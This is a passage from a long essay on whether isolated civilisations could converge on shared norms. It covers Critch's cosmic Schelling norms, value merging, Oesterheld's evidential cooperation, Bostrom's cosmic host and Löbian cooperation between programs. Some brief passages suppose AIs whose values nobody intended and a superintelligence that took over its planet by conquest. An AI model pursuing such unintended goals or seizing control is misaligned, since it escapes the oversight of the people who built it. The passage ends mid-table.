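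He thinks some moral questions are harder, such as whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. He speculates that the cosmic answer is "bad", but the question involves punishment, love, sex and maleness, and much of what humans think about these depends on our species' biology and history. Respondents from other civilisations would have to reason much further to find an answer as obvious as the Eiffel Tower.

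### Recognising a norm without following it

Critch's argument is mainly about civilisations recognising a norm, as distinct from endorsing it or adhering to it. A civilisation recognises "stealing is bad" as the cosmic Schelling norm if it knows that this is the most common answer in the matching game. It endorses the norm if it tells others that the norm is good, and adheres to it if it makes some real effort not to steal. A hypocritical civilisation endorses the norm but steals anyway. A cynical one might recognise the norm without endorsing it or adhering to it.

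Critch says he grew up near communities where most people were having premarital sex, yet anyone asked to match the others' answers in a survey would have said it was bad, confident that the others would say the same. Experiments on dividing money show a similar gap between what people call appropriate and what they do. In the standard version, 83% of Krupka and Weber's raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only 17% of the deciders who gave away no more than half chose it.

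Under this distinction, a norm with hardly any followers could be the cosmic Schelling answer. Critch imagines that 1% of the cosmic population follows a norm in favour of some behaviour, nobody follows the opposite norm, and the other 99% have no norm about it. The norm in favour could still be the Schelling answer if it is easy to work out that it is the more useful of the two. He also counts as a norm, though one with no known followers, "It's good to ingest 3g of uranium mixed with applesauce" at 3:05 pm on Tuesdays. The ordinary meaning of "cosmic norm" implies that civilisations obey it. Critch suspects that nearly every cosmic Schelling norm has some followers, but he does not estimate how many.

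### When the simple argument misleads

Respondents can't examine every possible argument, so they have to stop somewhere. Critch describes a respondent who thinks she understands how 10% of the population would answer, and expects 90% of that group to say that stealing is bad. That gives 9% of the population for "bad" and 1% for "good". If the rest of the population splits evenly, "bad" wins with 54%, a small lead that people trying to match each other can build on.

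The trouble is that the part she doesn't understand may not split evenly. Critch gives an example of his own:

| Share of the population | Answer to the plain question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Complex |

If someone just asked for opinions, "good" would win by 80% to 20%. But a civilisation that can follow only the simple reasons will see twice as many respondents for "bad" as for "good", so it will guess "bad".

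The winning answer in the matching game depends on what the 70% expect. Suppose everyone who relies on a simple reason guesses "bad", so "bad" starts with 30%. If the 70% know how numerous they are, they can all stay with "good" and win. But they may worry that few others have followed the complex reasoning, and fall back on the simple reasons as safer common ground. If slightly more than two sevenths of them do so, "bad" passes 50%. Critch thinks "good" has the better chance if more successful civilisations are better at understanding and selecting norms. Even then, he says, humans who had never thought of the complex reason would get the answer wrong.

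Critch concedes that the same thing could happen with stealing. A larger civilisation can examine longer arguments, which might overturn the short one. He speculates that a proof might someday rule this out for arguments of every length, but he doesn't offer one. His five steps therefore support "bad" as humans' best guess, and they support it more strongly if other civilisations are also limited to short arguments.

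### Splitting the question

Many human societies have forbidden theft among their own members while celebrating raids on their neighbours. Critch thinks such societies already accept that stealing is bad among those they coordinate with, but define that group narrowly. They could still work out that "bad" is the cosmic answer about stealing.

A commenter agreed that civilisations could answer the question about stealing, but thought they would find it unnatural because it lumps together stealing from the in-group and stealing from the out-group. The commenter argued that if the question were split in two, respondents would agree more naturally that theft within the group is bad and theft from outsiders is good. Critch supported splitting questions but disagreed about the result. He argued that two groups belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal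 fighting, so theft between them is theft within that system. He allowed that respondents might choose "from the out-group" if asked which kind of theft is better.

Critch's reply works best when the groups interact often. Two neighbouring countries that trade every day, for example, form a larger system that theft can damage. The commenter found the scale argument plausible but pointed out that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, and wondered how many civilisations would actively look for improvements that benefit everyone. Many might stumble from one arrangement to another until something worked well enough.

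Another commenter wasn't sure that Critch had given any argument that it is bad to steal from civilisations with which one has no causal connection. A civilisation might extend the norms it learned from its neighbours to strangers it can never meet. The commenter thought this more likely if power is widely shared and if coordination on larger scales, such as with aliens, is still to come. Critch answered that the causal/acausal distinction will eventually stop mattering to morality, because people will settle on a notion of causation based on computation. A further comment asked whether anything selects for that view among civilisations that survive and grow.

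Neighbours who stop robbing each other can both grow faster, which puts more people with that norm into the population, but a civilisation grows no faster by respecting the property of one it can never reach. It is therefore hard to see what would favour the norm between such civilisations, where any theft or invasion would have to be carried out through the locals. These are the cases that matter to acausal normalcy, and for them the argument relies on civilisations generalising a norm beyond the conditions that made it useful. The simplicity of "stealing is bad" gives them some reason to do so, since an exception for unreachable victims makes the rule longer. But that reason is weaker for a civilisation that already makes an exception for outsiders.

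### A civilisation where nobody asks permission

Wei Dai, the early proponent of updateless choice, drew an example from his own use of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software with little supervision. When one goes in the wrong direction, he terminates it and reclaims its resources, and his agents do the same to their own sub-agents. He then imagined a civilisation that works this way, with countless agents all aligned to one central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest, or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilisation might well think that stealing is good, because asking for permission and waiting for it wastes resources, or it might never consider stealing a moral issue.

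Wei Dai concluded that the norm depends on two human limitations. Humans can't make others share their values, so some people always have a motive to steal. They also can't create loyal workers at will, which limits what a thief can do with the proceeds.

Critch asked how often Wei Dai intervenes. A coding agent produces its output in small pieces called tokens. If Wei Dai stepped in after more than half of them, Critch thought it would be strange to call the program an agent in its own right, and that the boundary should go around the larger system containing both. If he stepped in rarely, Critch wanted to know why. Wei Dai doubted that this was relevant. His point was that theft stands out as a moral question because of how humans happen to live, and he suspected Critch had chosen it for that reason. Critch said he had reached the question through earlier mathematical work on boundaries.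 He added that every respondent in his thought experiment answers the same question, so it doesn't matter who would have raised it unprompted.

That settles whether Wei Dai's civilisation can take part in the game, but not what it would say. Under Critch's definition, reclaiming a coding agent's resources is not stealing if everyone expects it, because it upsets no one's expectations. Another commenter made the related point that these agents currently have no resource boundaries or rights to violate. So there may be very little stealing inside such a civilisation, and its members could still recognise "bad" as the answer most others would give. Its conquests are harder to fit into this account, because they do upset other people's expectations and the civilisation grows through them.

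Critch accepts that violent invasions probably happen, but argues that groups of civilisations would develop norms against them, just as groups of individuals do against theft. This is plausible where several civilisations of similar strength live near one another. But if one of them conquers the rest, no group remains to hold the norm, and the conqueror may have very many descendants. If most of the cosmic population descends from conquerors, the easy case for a norm against stealing leaves out much of the evidence.

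### Does the definition do all the work?

Critch defines stealing as something done without permission that destabilises expectations. Almost anyone would call that bad, so he considers the objection that his definition assumes his conclusion. He largely accepts this, replying that the starting arguments have to be nearly trivial because respondents everywhere need to be able to find them. He thinks the interesting part comes afterwards, when reasoning about other respondents turns a simple difference into widespread confidence about the answer.

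The reply is fair, but the result still depends heavily on how someone words the question. Reasoning about other respondents strengthens the answer that is already ahead, and the wording helps to decide which one that is. Many respondents would call "moving resources to where they will do the most good, without the delay of asking" good, and they could give a short argument for it. Yet some acts fit both this description and Critch's definition of stealing, such as breaking into a locked cabin to get medicine for an injured climber. Because the verdicts are pro tanto, both can be correct, with the break-in good in one respect and bad in another. The cosmic Schelling answers don't settle which respect matters more, so two civilisations could agree on every such answer and still treat the cabin's owner very differently.

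### Choosing the respondents

Critch acknowledges that someone who tries to imagine a cosmic population may really be imagining humans. To guard against this, he asks what norms a civilisation needs in order to function at all, rather than what aliens might happen to value. He also recommends looking for cases where the cosmic answer would contradict human intuitions, and judging those cases even-handedly.

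It is also unclear how to weight the respondents. The commenter who wanted to split the question about theft also suggested that, if respondents are weighted by resources, Critch has given too little weight to bacteria and to singletons that have consumed their home planets. A singleton is a single agent that controls a whole world. It has no neighbours to rob and may have no separate parts that could rob one another, so Critch's simple argument fits its situation poorly.

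Critch suggests letting the respondents help choose the distribution of minds. The procedure starts with some distribution D over possible minds, which assigns each kind of mind a share of the population. Every mind in D says which distribution it would consider cosmically general, and averaging their replies gives a new distribution, D′. Repeating the process with D′ gives D″, and so on. If the sequence settles down, the result is a kind of compromise about who counts. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would win in each of these distributions, for any reader who chooses D in good faith.

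A commenter feared that the sequence would instead end with solipsistic agents, who think that the population consists only of themselves. Suppose, for example, that 99% of D are sociable minds, each proposing a population that is 99% sociable and 1% solipsist. The other 1% are solipsists, who propose a population of only solipsists. The solipsists' share in D′ is then 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100%, or just under 2%. It rises every round, because sociable minds keep giving solipsists a little weight and get none back. Solipsists are a majority after 68 rounds, and their share eventually approaches 100%.

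Critch answered by asking whether solipsism is a scale-invariant norm. He thinks civilisations survive and grow better when their members act as though others exist and do valuable things. That is a good reason to expect few solipsists in D, but 1% was enough in the calculation. The sequence depends on which minds give weight to which others, not on how well each kind grows. Critch could fix this by reweighting the minds each round by how well they survive and grow, or by stopping after a few rounds. Either way, someone has to choose the procedure before consulting the respondents, and different civilisations might choose differently.

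### Why act on the answer?

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, didn't see what he was supposed to do with the concept. He wanted to act on his own morality, all things considered, and expected others to do the same. Sometimes that meant following an obvious shared rule, and sometimes pursuing his own interests. He suspected that if the cosmic population had to say whether people should follow their own sense of morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, it would choose the former, because the argument for it is simpler.

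Critch thought Habryka's attitude sounded healthy. He asked whether Habryka was questioning giving the cosmic answer any weight at all or only letting it decide everything, and Habryka said the former. Critch replied that leaving it out would mean ignoring something that belongs among "all things considered", at least for someone who cares about humanity's long-term future in space. He would argue hard against rounding its weight down to zero, but not that it outweighs other considerations.

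Critch's practical reasons are mostly about reputation and conflict. An agent known to follow simple, widely recognised norms has more potential partners and avoids the continuing losses of hostile relations. Other civilisations might see Earth as a promising partner instead of a threat to contain. Accepting these reasons doesn't require believing in anything acausal, because the benefits come through later meetings or through observers who are already watching.

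Civilisations that will never meet or observe one another need a different reason to cooperate. Evidential and updateless reasoners may have one, but only if their behaviour is linked to the others' behaviour, whereas Critch's argument is about what the others would say. In the game with two buttons, both players might know that nearly everyone would call cooperating good, but each would still need some reason to think that the other will press the button.

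## Two rival accounts, merged values and a cosmic host

Critch expects isolated civilisations to keep their own values and agree on rules of conduct. They might instead agree on what to value, and then a rule about theft or consent would matter only where it served the shared goal. Or a group of far more powerful beings may have settled the rules long ago, in which case newcomers like humanity would have to discover the rules and decide whether to follow them.

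### Merging values instead of agreeing on rules

Wei Dai raised the first possibility in 2023, in a comment on *Acausal normalcy*. He asked Critch why isolated civilisations would deal with each other through norms. Each might instead work out its ultimate values, encode them in a utility function, which scores every outcome by those values, and then merge that function with everyone else's. Dai didn't know how to tell which would happen. He added that if civilisations like ours often lose control of the AI they build, most of the participants may be AIs whose values nobody intended, which makes it even harder to guess what they would agree on.

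The essayist Scott Alexander had already described the boldest version of a merger in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which he published on April Fools' Day, joking that the date let him claim he was only kidding. He begins with two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, that meet in space. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip-maker has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can avoid fighting by each rewriting itself as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander calls this a values handshake.

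Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 galaxies are at stake and a war would wreck 30 of them. If they fight, the paperclip-maker can expect 60% of the remaining 70, or 42 galaxies, and the thumbtack-maker 28. If they merge, they get 60 and 40. The merged agent can also use each galaxy for whichever product suits it better, and deal with any third party as one.

Alexander then extends the handshake to superintelligences in different universes. Each estimates which others exist, calculates how they would negotiate, and replaces its own values with an average of everyone's. He argues that joining this pact is always selfishly better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence joins and they act as one. The pact could give weaker members less weight, but the strong might decide against this because any of them could have been weak, reasoning like the updateless agent who pays $100 after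 losing a coin toss. In that case the pact maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join, which utilitarians already regard as the moral law.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a civilisation always gains by joining. Civilisations that can't reach each other have no war to avoid, which removes the handshake's largest benefit. They can still gain from differences in circumstances that let each serve the other's values with little loss to its own. Suppose a civilisation with a thousand galaxies joins on equal terms with one that has a single galaxy. If their values have nothing in common, the larger one gives up about half of what it has and gets half a galaxy in return. It might have accepted those terms before knowing which of the two it would be, but once it knows, it has a selfish reason to refuse unless it is updateless.

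### Cooperation between similar reasoners

Oesterheld reaches a compromise over values more cautiously, and without a pact. His idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is to cooperate with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence of how similar reasoners choose.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society with art, science and exploration, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things, but it also contains a great deal of suffering that she could relieve with little sacrifice. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

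The people an agent helps don't have to be the ones who help her. In another of Oesterheld's examples, six people sit in a circle, and each can either give $5 to the next person or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who gives to her, but if all six reason alike, anyone who gives can expect to receive, so they each get $5 instead of $2. By contrast, each trader in the story of paperclips and happy animals must find a partner that wants what the trader can supply.

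Suppose n agents always make matching choices. Each can produce either b units of good by her own values or c units for each of k others picked at random. If all choose to help others, they hand out nkc units among n agents, so each can expect kc. Helping others is therefore better whenever kc is greater than b. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it gives no extra weight to an agent's own values. If k is 1, an agent should serve a stranger's values whenever she can do so even slightly more effectively than her own.

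Oesterheld argues that a half-hearted compromise wastes some of these gains. Suppose two agents each weight their own values 1.5 times as much as the other's, and each must choose between 10 units for herself and 12 for the other. Each keeps the 10, because it counts as 15 against 12. If they had weighted both sets of values equally, each would have given 12 and received 12. He concludes that all participants should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

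One reader of *Acausal normalcy* concluded from this that there is one optimal compromise morality and that anyone who deviates from it forgoes gains. On this view, a person's own values should have very little influence on what she does, because they are one sample from the values held across the universe. If that is right, civilisations have little need for a separate code of conduct, because they can use the compromise morality to decide how to act.

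A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports part of this. It assumes that every participant's preferences, and those of the compromise, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows one participant to have all the weight, so it leaves open whether there is only one compromise. Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always leave some gains unrealized, but he has no formal proof, and many of his arguments assume that the agents' choices match perfectly.

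The compromise also doesn't cover every agent. Another reader of Critch's essay objected that ECL works only between agents whose decisions are linked, who may be a fairly small sample, and that the nested simulations in the usual story are there to create a link where there was none. Oesterheld again answers that weak links to many agents add up. Even if 99.99% of agents have no link with us, making each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate would yield ten million more cooperators.

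That is a good reply to the worry that ECL has no effect, but it doesn't restore the single compromise. A weaker link requires a larger benefit to justify the sacrifice, so agents with strong links to different groups might settle on different compromises. Oesterheld leaves open how much agents would cluster in this way.

He does limit whom participants can exclude. They can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate in this way, because doing so is no evidence that anyone will exclude them. Excluding anyone else is risky, because a participant who searches for a rule that excludes others to her own advantage has reason to think that others are searching for one that excludes her.

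The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists contributions to these questions up to 2025. The organisation, which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

### Whom to merge with, and how

Critch replied to Wei Dai that civilisations can't merge their values without norms about merging. They have to decide whether to merge, with whom, how far and by what method. Merging also leaves a civilisation vulnerable, because a prospective partner may have modified itself into a "utility monster", with hugely exaggerated preferences, to dominate the result.

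The method matters a great deal. Two civilisations could add their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or multiply them, as in the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Suppose they have to choose between two outcomes. One is worth 6 to each, written (6, 6). The other is worth 1 to the first civilisation and 9 to the second, written (1, 9). The second civilisation then multiplies all its stated utilities by ten.

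| Method | Score of (6, 6) | Score of (1, 9) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original numbers | 12 | 10 | (6, 6) |
| Product, original numbers | 36 | 9 | (6, 6) |
| Sum, after multiplying by ten | 66 | 91 | (1, 9) |
| Product, after multiplying by ten | 360 | 90 | (6, 6) |

Multiplying one side's numbers by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the outcomes keep the same ranking. With sums, the second civilisation gets its favourite outcome just by using bigger numbers. It doesn't have to lie, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. An agent who assigns 6 and 9 to two outcomes has the same preferences as one who assigns 60 and 90.

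An obvious remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but Oesterheld points out that this can be unfair. One agent might long for a single outcome that is hardly ever possible, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad. The first agent's utilities are close to 0 in nearly every real decision, so the second gets its way almost every time, and the first has little reason to take part. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, but he says more research is needed on how to measure that gain.

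Multiplication has weaknesses too. Nash's method multiplies what each side gains over what it would have without a deal, and the table assumes that both would have nothing. Suppose the second civilisation convinces the first that it could get 5.5 on its own. It would then gain only 0.5 from (6, 6) but 3.5 from (1, 9), so the products become 3 and 3.5 and the method picks (1, 9). It could instead claim that (6, 6) is worth only 1 to it, which makes the products 6 and 9. A partner that predicts well might detect either lie. But if the second civilisation has really changed its preferences so that (6, 6) is worth only 1 to it, there is no lie to detect, and the two need a rule about whether its old or new preferences count.

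Alexander's handshake has a gap in the same place. Suppose there are 100 stars, each equally good for making paperclips or thumbtacks. A successor that maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, will use all 100 stars for paperclips, because that scores 60 and the promised 60–40 split scores only 52. The thumbtack-maker would get nothing, so it wouldn't agree. The successor would produce the promised split if it instead maximised the number of paperclip stars to the power 0.6 multiplied by the number of thumbtack stars to the power 0.4. Oesterheld runs into a similar difficulty when three people with different tastes share two flavours of cake. Unless there is a tie, any weighted sum assigns all of each flavour to one person, so at least one person gets no cake.

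Critch cited the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's observation that adding the parties' utilities is like having no boundary between them, while multiplying them is like having one. If utilities are added, a large enough gain to one party can make up for the other losing everything, but if they are multiplied, any outcome that leaves either party with nothing scores zero. Critch also argued that a merger of all civilisations would need to withstand rival mergers. If it gave three civilisations 10 units each, but two of them could get 12 each by merging without the third, those two would leave.

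Parties that share values may also not know who should do what. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, a trillionaire writes to twenty people who can't communicate. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Even if all twenty want exactly five replies, none of them knows whether to reply. If they all reason identically, their best strategy is to each reply with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20% of the time. But if the letters are numbered from 1 to 20, they can all settle on the lowest five as the obvious choice and succeed every time. So civilisations that had merged their values completely would sometimes still need Schelling points.

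Oesterheld thinks such cases may be uncommon across a multiverse. He proves that if each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each region, the compromise utility is too. Each civilisation can then improve its own region without knowing what the others are doing. The assumption fails for a civilisation that, for example, wants a certain theorem proved somewhere but doesn't care about a second proof.

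Critch concludes that handling boundaries is more fundamental than handling utilities. His examples show that merging requires some rules, but a rule about whether to add or multiply utilities is very different from a rule about asking before entering someone's home. Civilisations might also need the rules only while they are merging, so Wei Dai could accept all of Critch's reply and still expect their combined values to decide everything afterwards.

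### Bostrom's cosmic host

The parties to a merger help set its terms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a universe in which the terms may already exist. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, beings running our world as a simulation, or a god.

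Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could. Many of the reasons for expecting distant civilisations are also reasons for expecting very advanced ones. If we live in a simulation, at least one simulator exists. Some religions describe beings who would qualify. Humanity could also create a host later by building superintelligence.

Some regions may be out of the host's physical reach. It could still care about what happens there, for the residents' own sake or for strategic reasons. For example, one member of the host might want a resident to behave well because a second member models the resident's behaviour and will treat the first member accordingly. The host could also influence these regions by doing things in its own territory that the residents care about, on condition that its models of them behave as it wishes.

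Bostrom describes two main kinds of route to norms among the host's members. In the first, the members come to want much the same things before they deal with one another. He reports that some people believe sufficiently enlightened individuals converge on the same preferences. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might converge too, and he doesn't think that human societies' failure to converge so far is strong evidence that they never will. Even when civilisations lose control of their AI, the resulting AIs might nearly all go wrong in the same direction.

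The other kind of route is for members with different preferences to learn to coordinate. If they can interact, norms might develop much as they have among humans. Otherwise, each member might model the others' choices and adjust its own. Even members in conflict may want a common norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop fighting.

Similar preferences would not necessarily produce agreement. In one of Bostrom's examples, every superintelligence has the preference "I want high reward", but they want different things because each means itself by "I". Convergence would help most if the members wanted the same state of the world, whoever brought it about. Critch's convergence argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* requires less, since respondents need only predict the most common verdict.

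### Reasons to respect the host's norms

Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting such norms. The prudential reason is that what happens to us, or to things we care about, may depend on how we behave. He offers three possible grounds for a moral reason.

The first, which he calls constitutive, is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. Truths about right and wrong would then be truths about these norms, or about an idealised version of them. A philosopher who thinks morality consists of facts independent of anyone's agreement will reject this. If the actual norms defined morality, a host that had agreed on something cruel would make cruelty right. Appealing to idealised norms avoids this, but it requires a standard for what counts as an improvement, which the actual norms can't supply.

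The derivative ground doesn't depend on what morality ultimately is. Bostrom compares humanity to a traveller whose companions in a sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to close it. Similarly, a guest may have a reason to follow house rules that seem odd to her, and a new immigrant may have a reason to obey a mildly harmful law even when nobody would catch her breaking it. Such reasons are compatible with most moral theories, so this ground is the most widely acceptable of the three.

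But the traveller has heard what her companions want, while humanity has heard nothing from the host. The guest also knows that she is in someone else's house, while Earth may well be our own. The comparison with a guest fits much better if we are living in a simulation. If the host consists of civilisations that can never reach us, its wishes are more like a request from strangers on another continent about how we run our home.

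The epistemic ground is for people who do believe in independent moral facts. The host's members know far more than we do in almost every other field, so there seems little reason to think that our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, is better at discovering moral truths. Perhaps we should mostly defer to their opinions, as far as we can guess them.

Bostrom recognises that our own moral thinking might be our only access to the host's moral opinions. He suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings with a different evolutionary origin, and keeping options open until we know more. A careful moral philosopher would give the same sensible advice without mentioning a host. The host adds a reason to be less confident in our own answers, but that reason depends on how its members came to dominate. If they did so by outfighting everyone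 else, their success would be much stronger evidence of strategic skill than of moral insight.

### Deference and having a say

In *Acausal normalcy*, every civilisation has some say in what acausal society values. Bostrom instead advises newcomers to approach the cosmic host with humility, deference and goodwill. He describes a good cosmic citizen as one that cooperates broadly, contributes to the whole and doesn't over-assert itself.

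The difference is partly one of emphasis. Bostrom allows that citizens may have some legitimate influence over the norms, and may use some of their resources as they please. But he thinks the cosmic order as a whole would determine how much a civilisation may try to influence the norms, rather than that civilisation's own moral views. Votes might go by person, by civilisation or by unit of energy, and earlier or more powerful civilisations might get more. He thinks we shouldn't insist unconditionally on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

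The choice of scheme can reverse a decision. If 99 civilisations have one unit of energy each and one more has 9,901, the 99 hold 99% of the votes when each civilisation gets one vote, but less than 1% when each unit of energy does. Critch doesn't specify a scheme either, but his embargoes let a small civilisation act without waiting for permission. Bostrom's newcomer could do the same only if the existing order allowed it, and the newcomer would first have to find out what that order was.

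Bostrom also warns that the host may judge how newcomers reach their conclusions as well as what they conclude. He suggests that a hard maximising attitude might itself be wrong, and that game theory may be morally suspect. If so, a civilisation that carefully calculates its best terms for a merger could offend the beings it hopes to join. He applies the same outlook to building superintelligent AI, which he thinks should become a good cosmic citizen.

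### What the host account assumes

In March 2026, a LessWrong analysis called *What can we say about the cosmic host* asked whether any of this can be made concrete. It sets out a ladder of assumptions beneath Bostrom's argument, in which each one depends on those before it:

1. Some version of rationality is a useful basis for understanding superintelligences and alien civilisations.
2. At least some such civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, including without contact.
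3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
4. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence can discover what those preferences are.

The chance that every assumption in a chain like this is true falls quickly as the chain gets longer. For illustration, if each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time. At 50% each, all five would be true about 3% of the time. But even a small chance of offending a very powerful host might be a prudential reason for care.

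The first assumption may be weaker than it looks. The analysis cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution doesn't tend to produce minds like ours. Octopuses, for example, have dexterous limbs but nothing like human technology. A species could be well adapted to its environment without having any concept of a norm.

Advanced civilisations might also be unable or unwilling to act as a host. Some might not care what happens elsewhere. Others might hide for fear of attack, or shut down for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg answer part of this objection by arguing that a single splinter group can start colonising even if the rest of its society prefers to stay home. But if most advanced civilisations remain outside the host, there is less reason to treat its preferences as binding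 on anyone.

On the fifth assumption, a superintelligence may not be able to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists, and might need evidence from a search for alien life. A companion post, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, explores how current language models reason about these questions.

### Contact, influence and correlation

*What can we say about the cosmic host* also distinguishes three ways in which norms could form, and each can fail for different reasons.

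Civilisations in contact could develop norms as human societies do, through repeated dealings between parties of similar strength, but distance makes this difficult. If two civilisations are a thousand light years apart, a question and its answer take two thousand years, so they may in effect deal with each other only once. Each side can check what the other does at their shared border but not deep inside its territory, so their norms might cover only conduct at the border.

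Contact between unequal civilisations may not produce norms at all. The analysis defines a norm as a standard that several agents understand, expect one another to follow, and sustain through mutual enforcement or restraint. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination rather than a norm. A weaker civilisation would still have prudential reasons to obey such a rule, but weaker moral ones.

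The second way is influence. A strong civilisation might shape what happens beyond its territory without governing it, as great powers on Earth have often done, because this takes fewer resources than conquest. Long delays make repeated bargaining impractical, so the civilisation would need to fix its policies in advance, and others would need to believe it would keep to them. This fails if promises aren't credible across interstellar distances, or if conquest is easier.

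The third mechanism is correlation, which is also the mechanism behind ECL. It is the only one open to civilisations that can never send each other anything. The analysis describes it as the most speculative, because very different civilisations might have different decision theories or background beliefs, which would make their models of one another unreliable. The norms of Bostrom's host face the same difficulty as ECL between such civilisations, because they would depend on the same links between decisions.

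The analysis then suggests a minimal set of norms that cooperative agents in a large universe might adopt. They would keep their beliefs accurate, give some moral weight to every being that can matter morally, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, compromise with agents whose decisions are linked to theirs, and avoid irreversible destruction. It claims that any rational agent, uncertain about a large cosmos, would have self-interested reasons to adopt these norms. That is plausible for keeping beliefs accurate but harder to accept for giving others moral weight, since an agent can often do well by ignoring beings who have no power over it and no link to its decisions.

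This list does not include consent, which is central to Critch's. A civilisation could follow all five norms and still enter another's territory uninvited to prevent extreme suffering there, whereas Critch would have it ask first.

There may also be no host yet. If humanity is among the first civilisations to think about these questions, no agreement may exist for it to respect, and its own conduct might help form one. On this analysis, being early probably would not entitle humans to spread their values through space, since those values may be peculiar to creatures with our bodies and history, and an early civilisation might do better to preserve its options and avoid irreversible damage to its own planet.

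## Can agreement be reached by reasoning instead of simulation?

Critch's case against simulated bargaining depends on reasoners being able to predict what a process will do without running it. In 2026 a reader suggested simulating a sample of agents to see which norms they settle on. Critch agreed that this could work in principle, but expected it to be less efficient than reading and writing arguments. He gave the example of a short program that starts with n at 0, adds 3 until n is at least 1,000, and then prints the result, 1,002. Running the program takes 334 additions, one of which brings n to 501. A person can predict the output by finding the first multiple of 3 that is at least 1,000, probably without ever thinking of 501.

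That program is unusually regular. Another program might halve n when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and stop when n reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and n climbs above 9,000 on the way, and the usual way to find this out is to run the program. A civilisation's decisions could resemble either program, but they also pose a difficulty that neither program does, because A's decision depends on B's and B's depends on A's. Critch's answer comes from provability logic, the study of what proof systems can prove about their own proofs.

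### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

Logicians write ⊢x when a proof system proves the statement x. They write □x, read "box x", for the statement, within the system, that x has a proof. A system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express □x because logicians can number every formula and proof. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, like "this number divides that one".

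By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □x → x only for statements x that it can already prove, even though □x → x just means that x is true if it has a proof. In symbols, if ⊢□x → x, then ⊢x. Suppose x is "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" would have proved its own consistency, but by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

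Programs can also use this result to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two-button game. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. One simple program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, but if someone adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, both defect.

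A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Critch has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against itself, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Most expected both searches to fail, because neither program will cooperate until it has proved that the other will.

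Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a proof, FairBot's search will find it and FairBot will cooperate, which makes p true. The proof system can derive this from FairBot's code, so ⊢□p → p. By Löb's theorem, ⊢p, so both programs find a proof of p and cooperate.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation as long as its proof system proves only truths. If the opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Critch argues that neither could gain a dollar by printing "defect", because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A causal reasoner would think the gain was possible, since neither printout affects the other.

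### Payor's Lemma

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch recommends a simpler result by James Payor. By Payor's Lemma, if ⊢□(□x → x) → x, then ⊢x. Its proof uses two rules. By necessitation, if the system proves x, it also proves □x. By distributivity, if the system proves □(x → y), it also proves □x → □y, because combining a proof of "x implies y" with a proof of x gives a proof of y.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* restates the proof as remarks about a group deciding whether to cooperate. We can do the same for a norm. Let x be "everyone in the group supports the rule that people should keep their promises". Call the group reliable if □x → x, meaning that if it can prove that everyone will support the rule, then everyone will. A group that misunderstands itself might fail this test. The lemma assumes that a proof of the group's reliability would make everyone support the rule.

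| Line | Formula | Justification | Meaning for the rule about promises |
|---|---|---|---|
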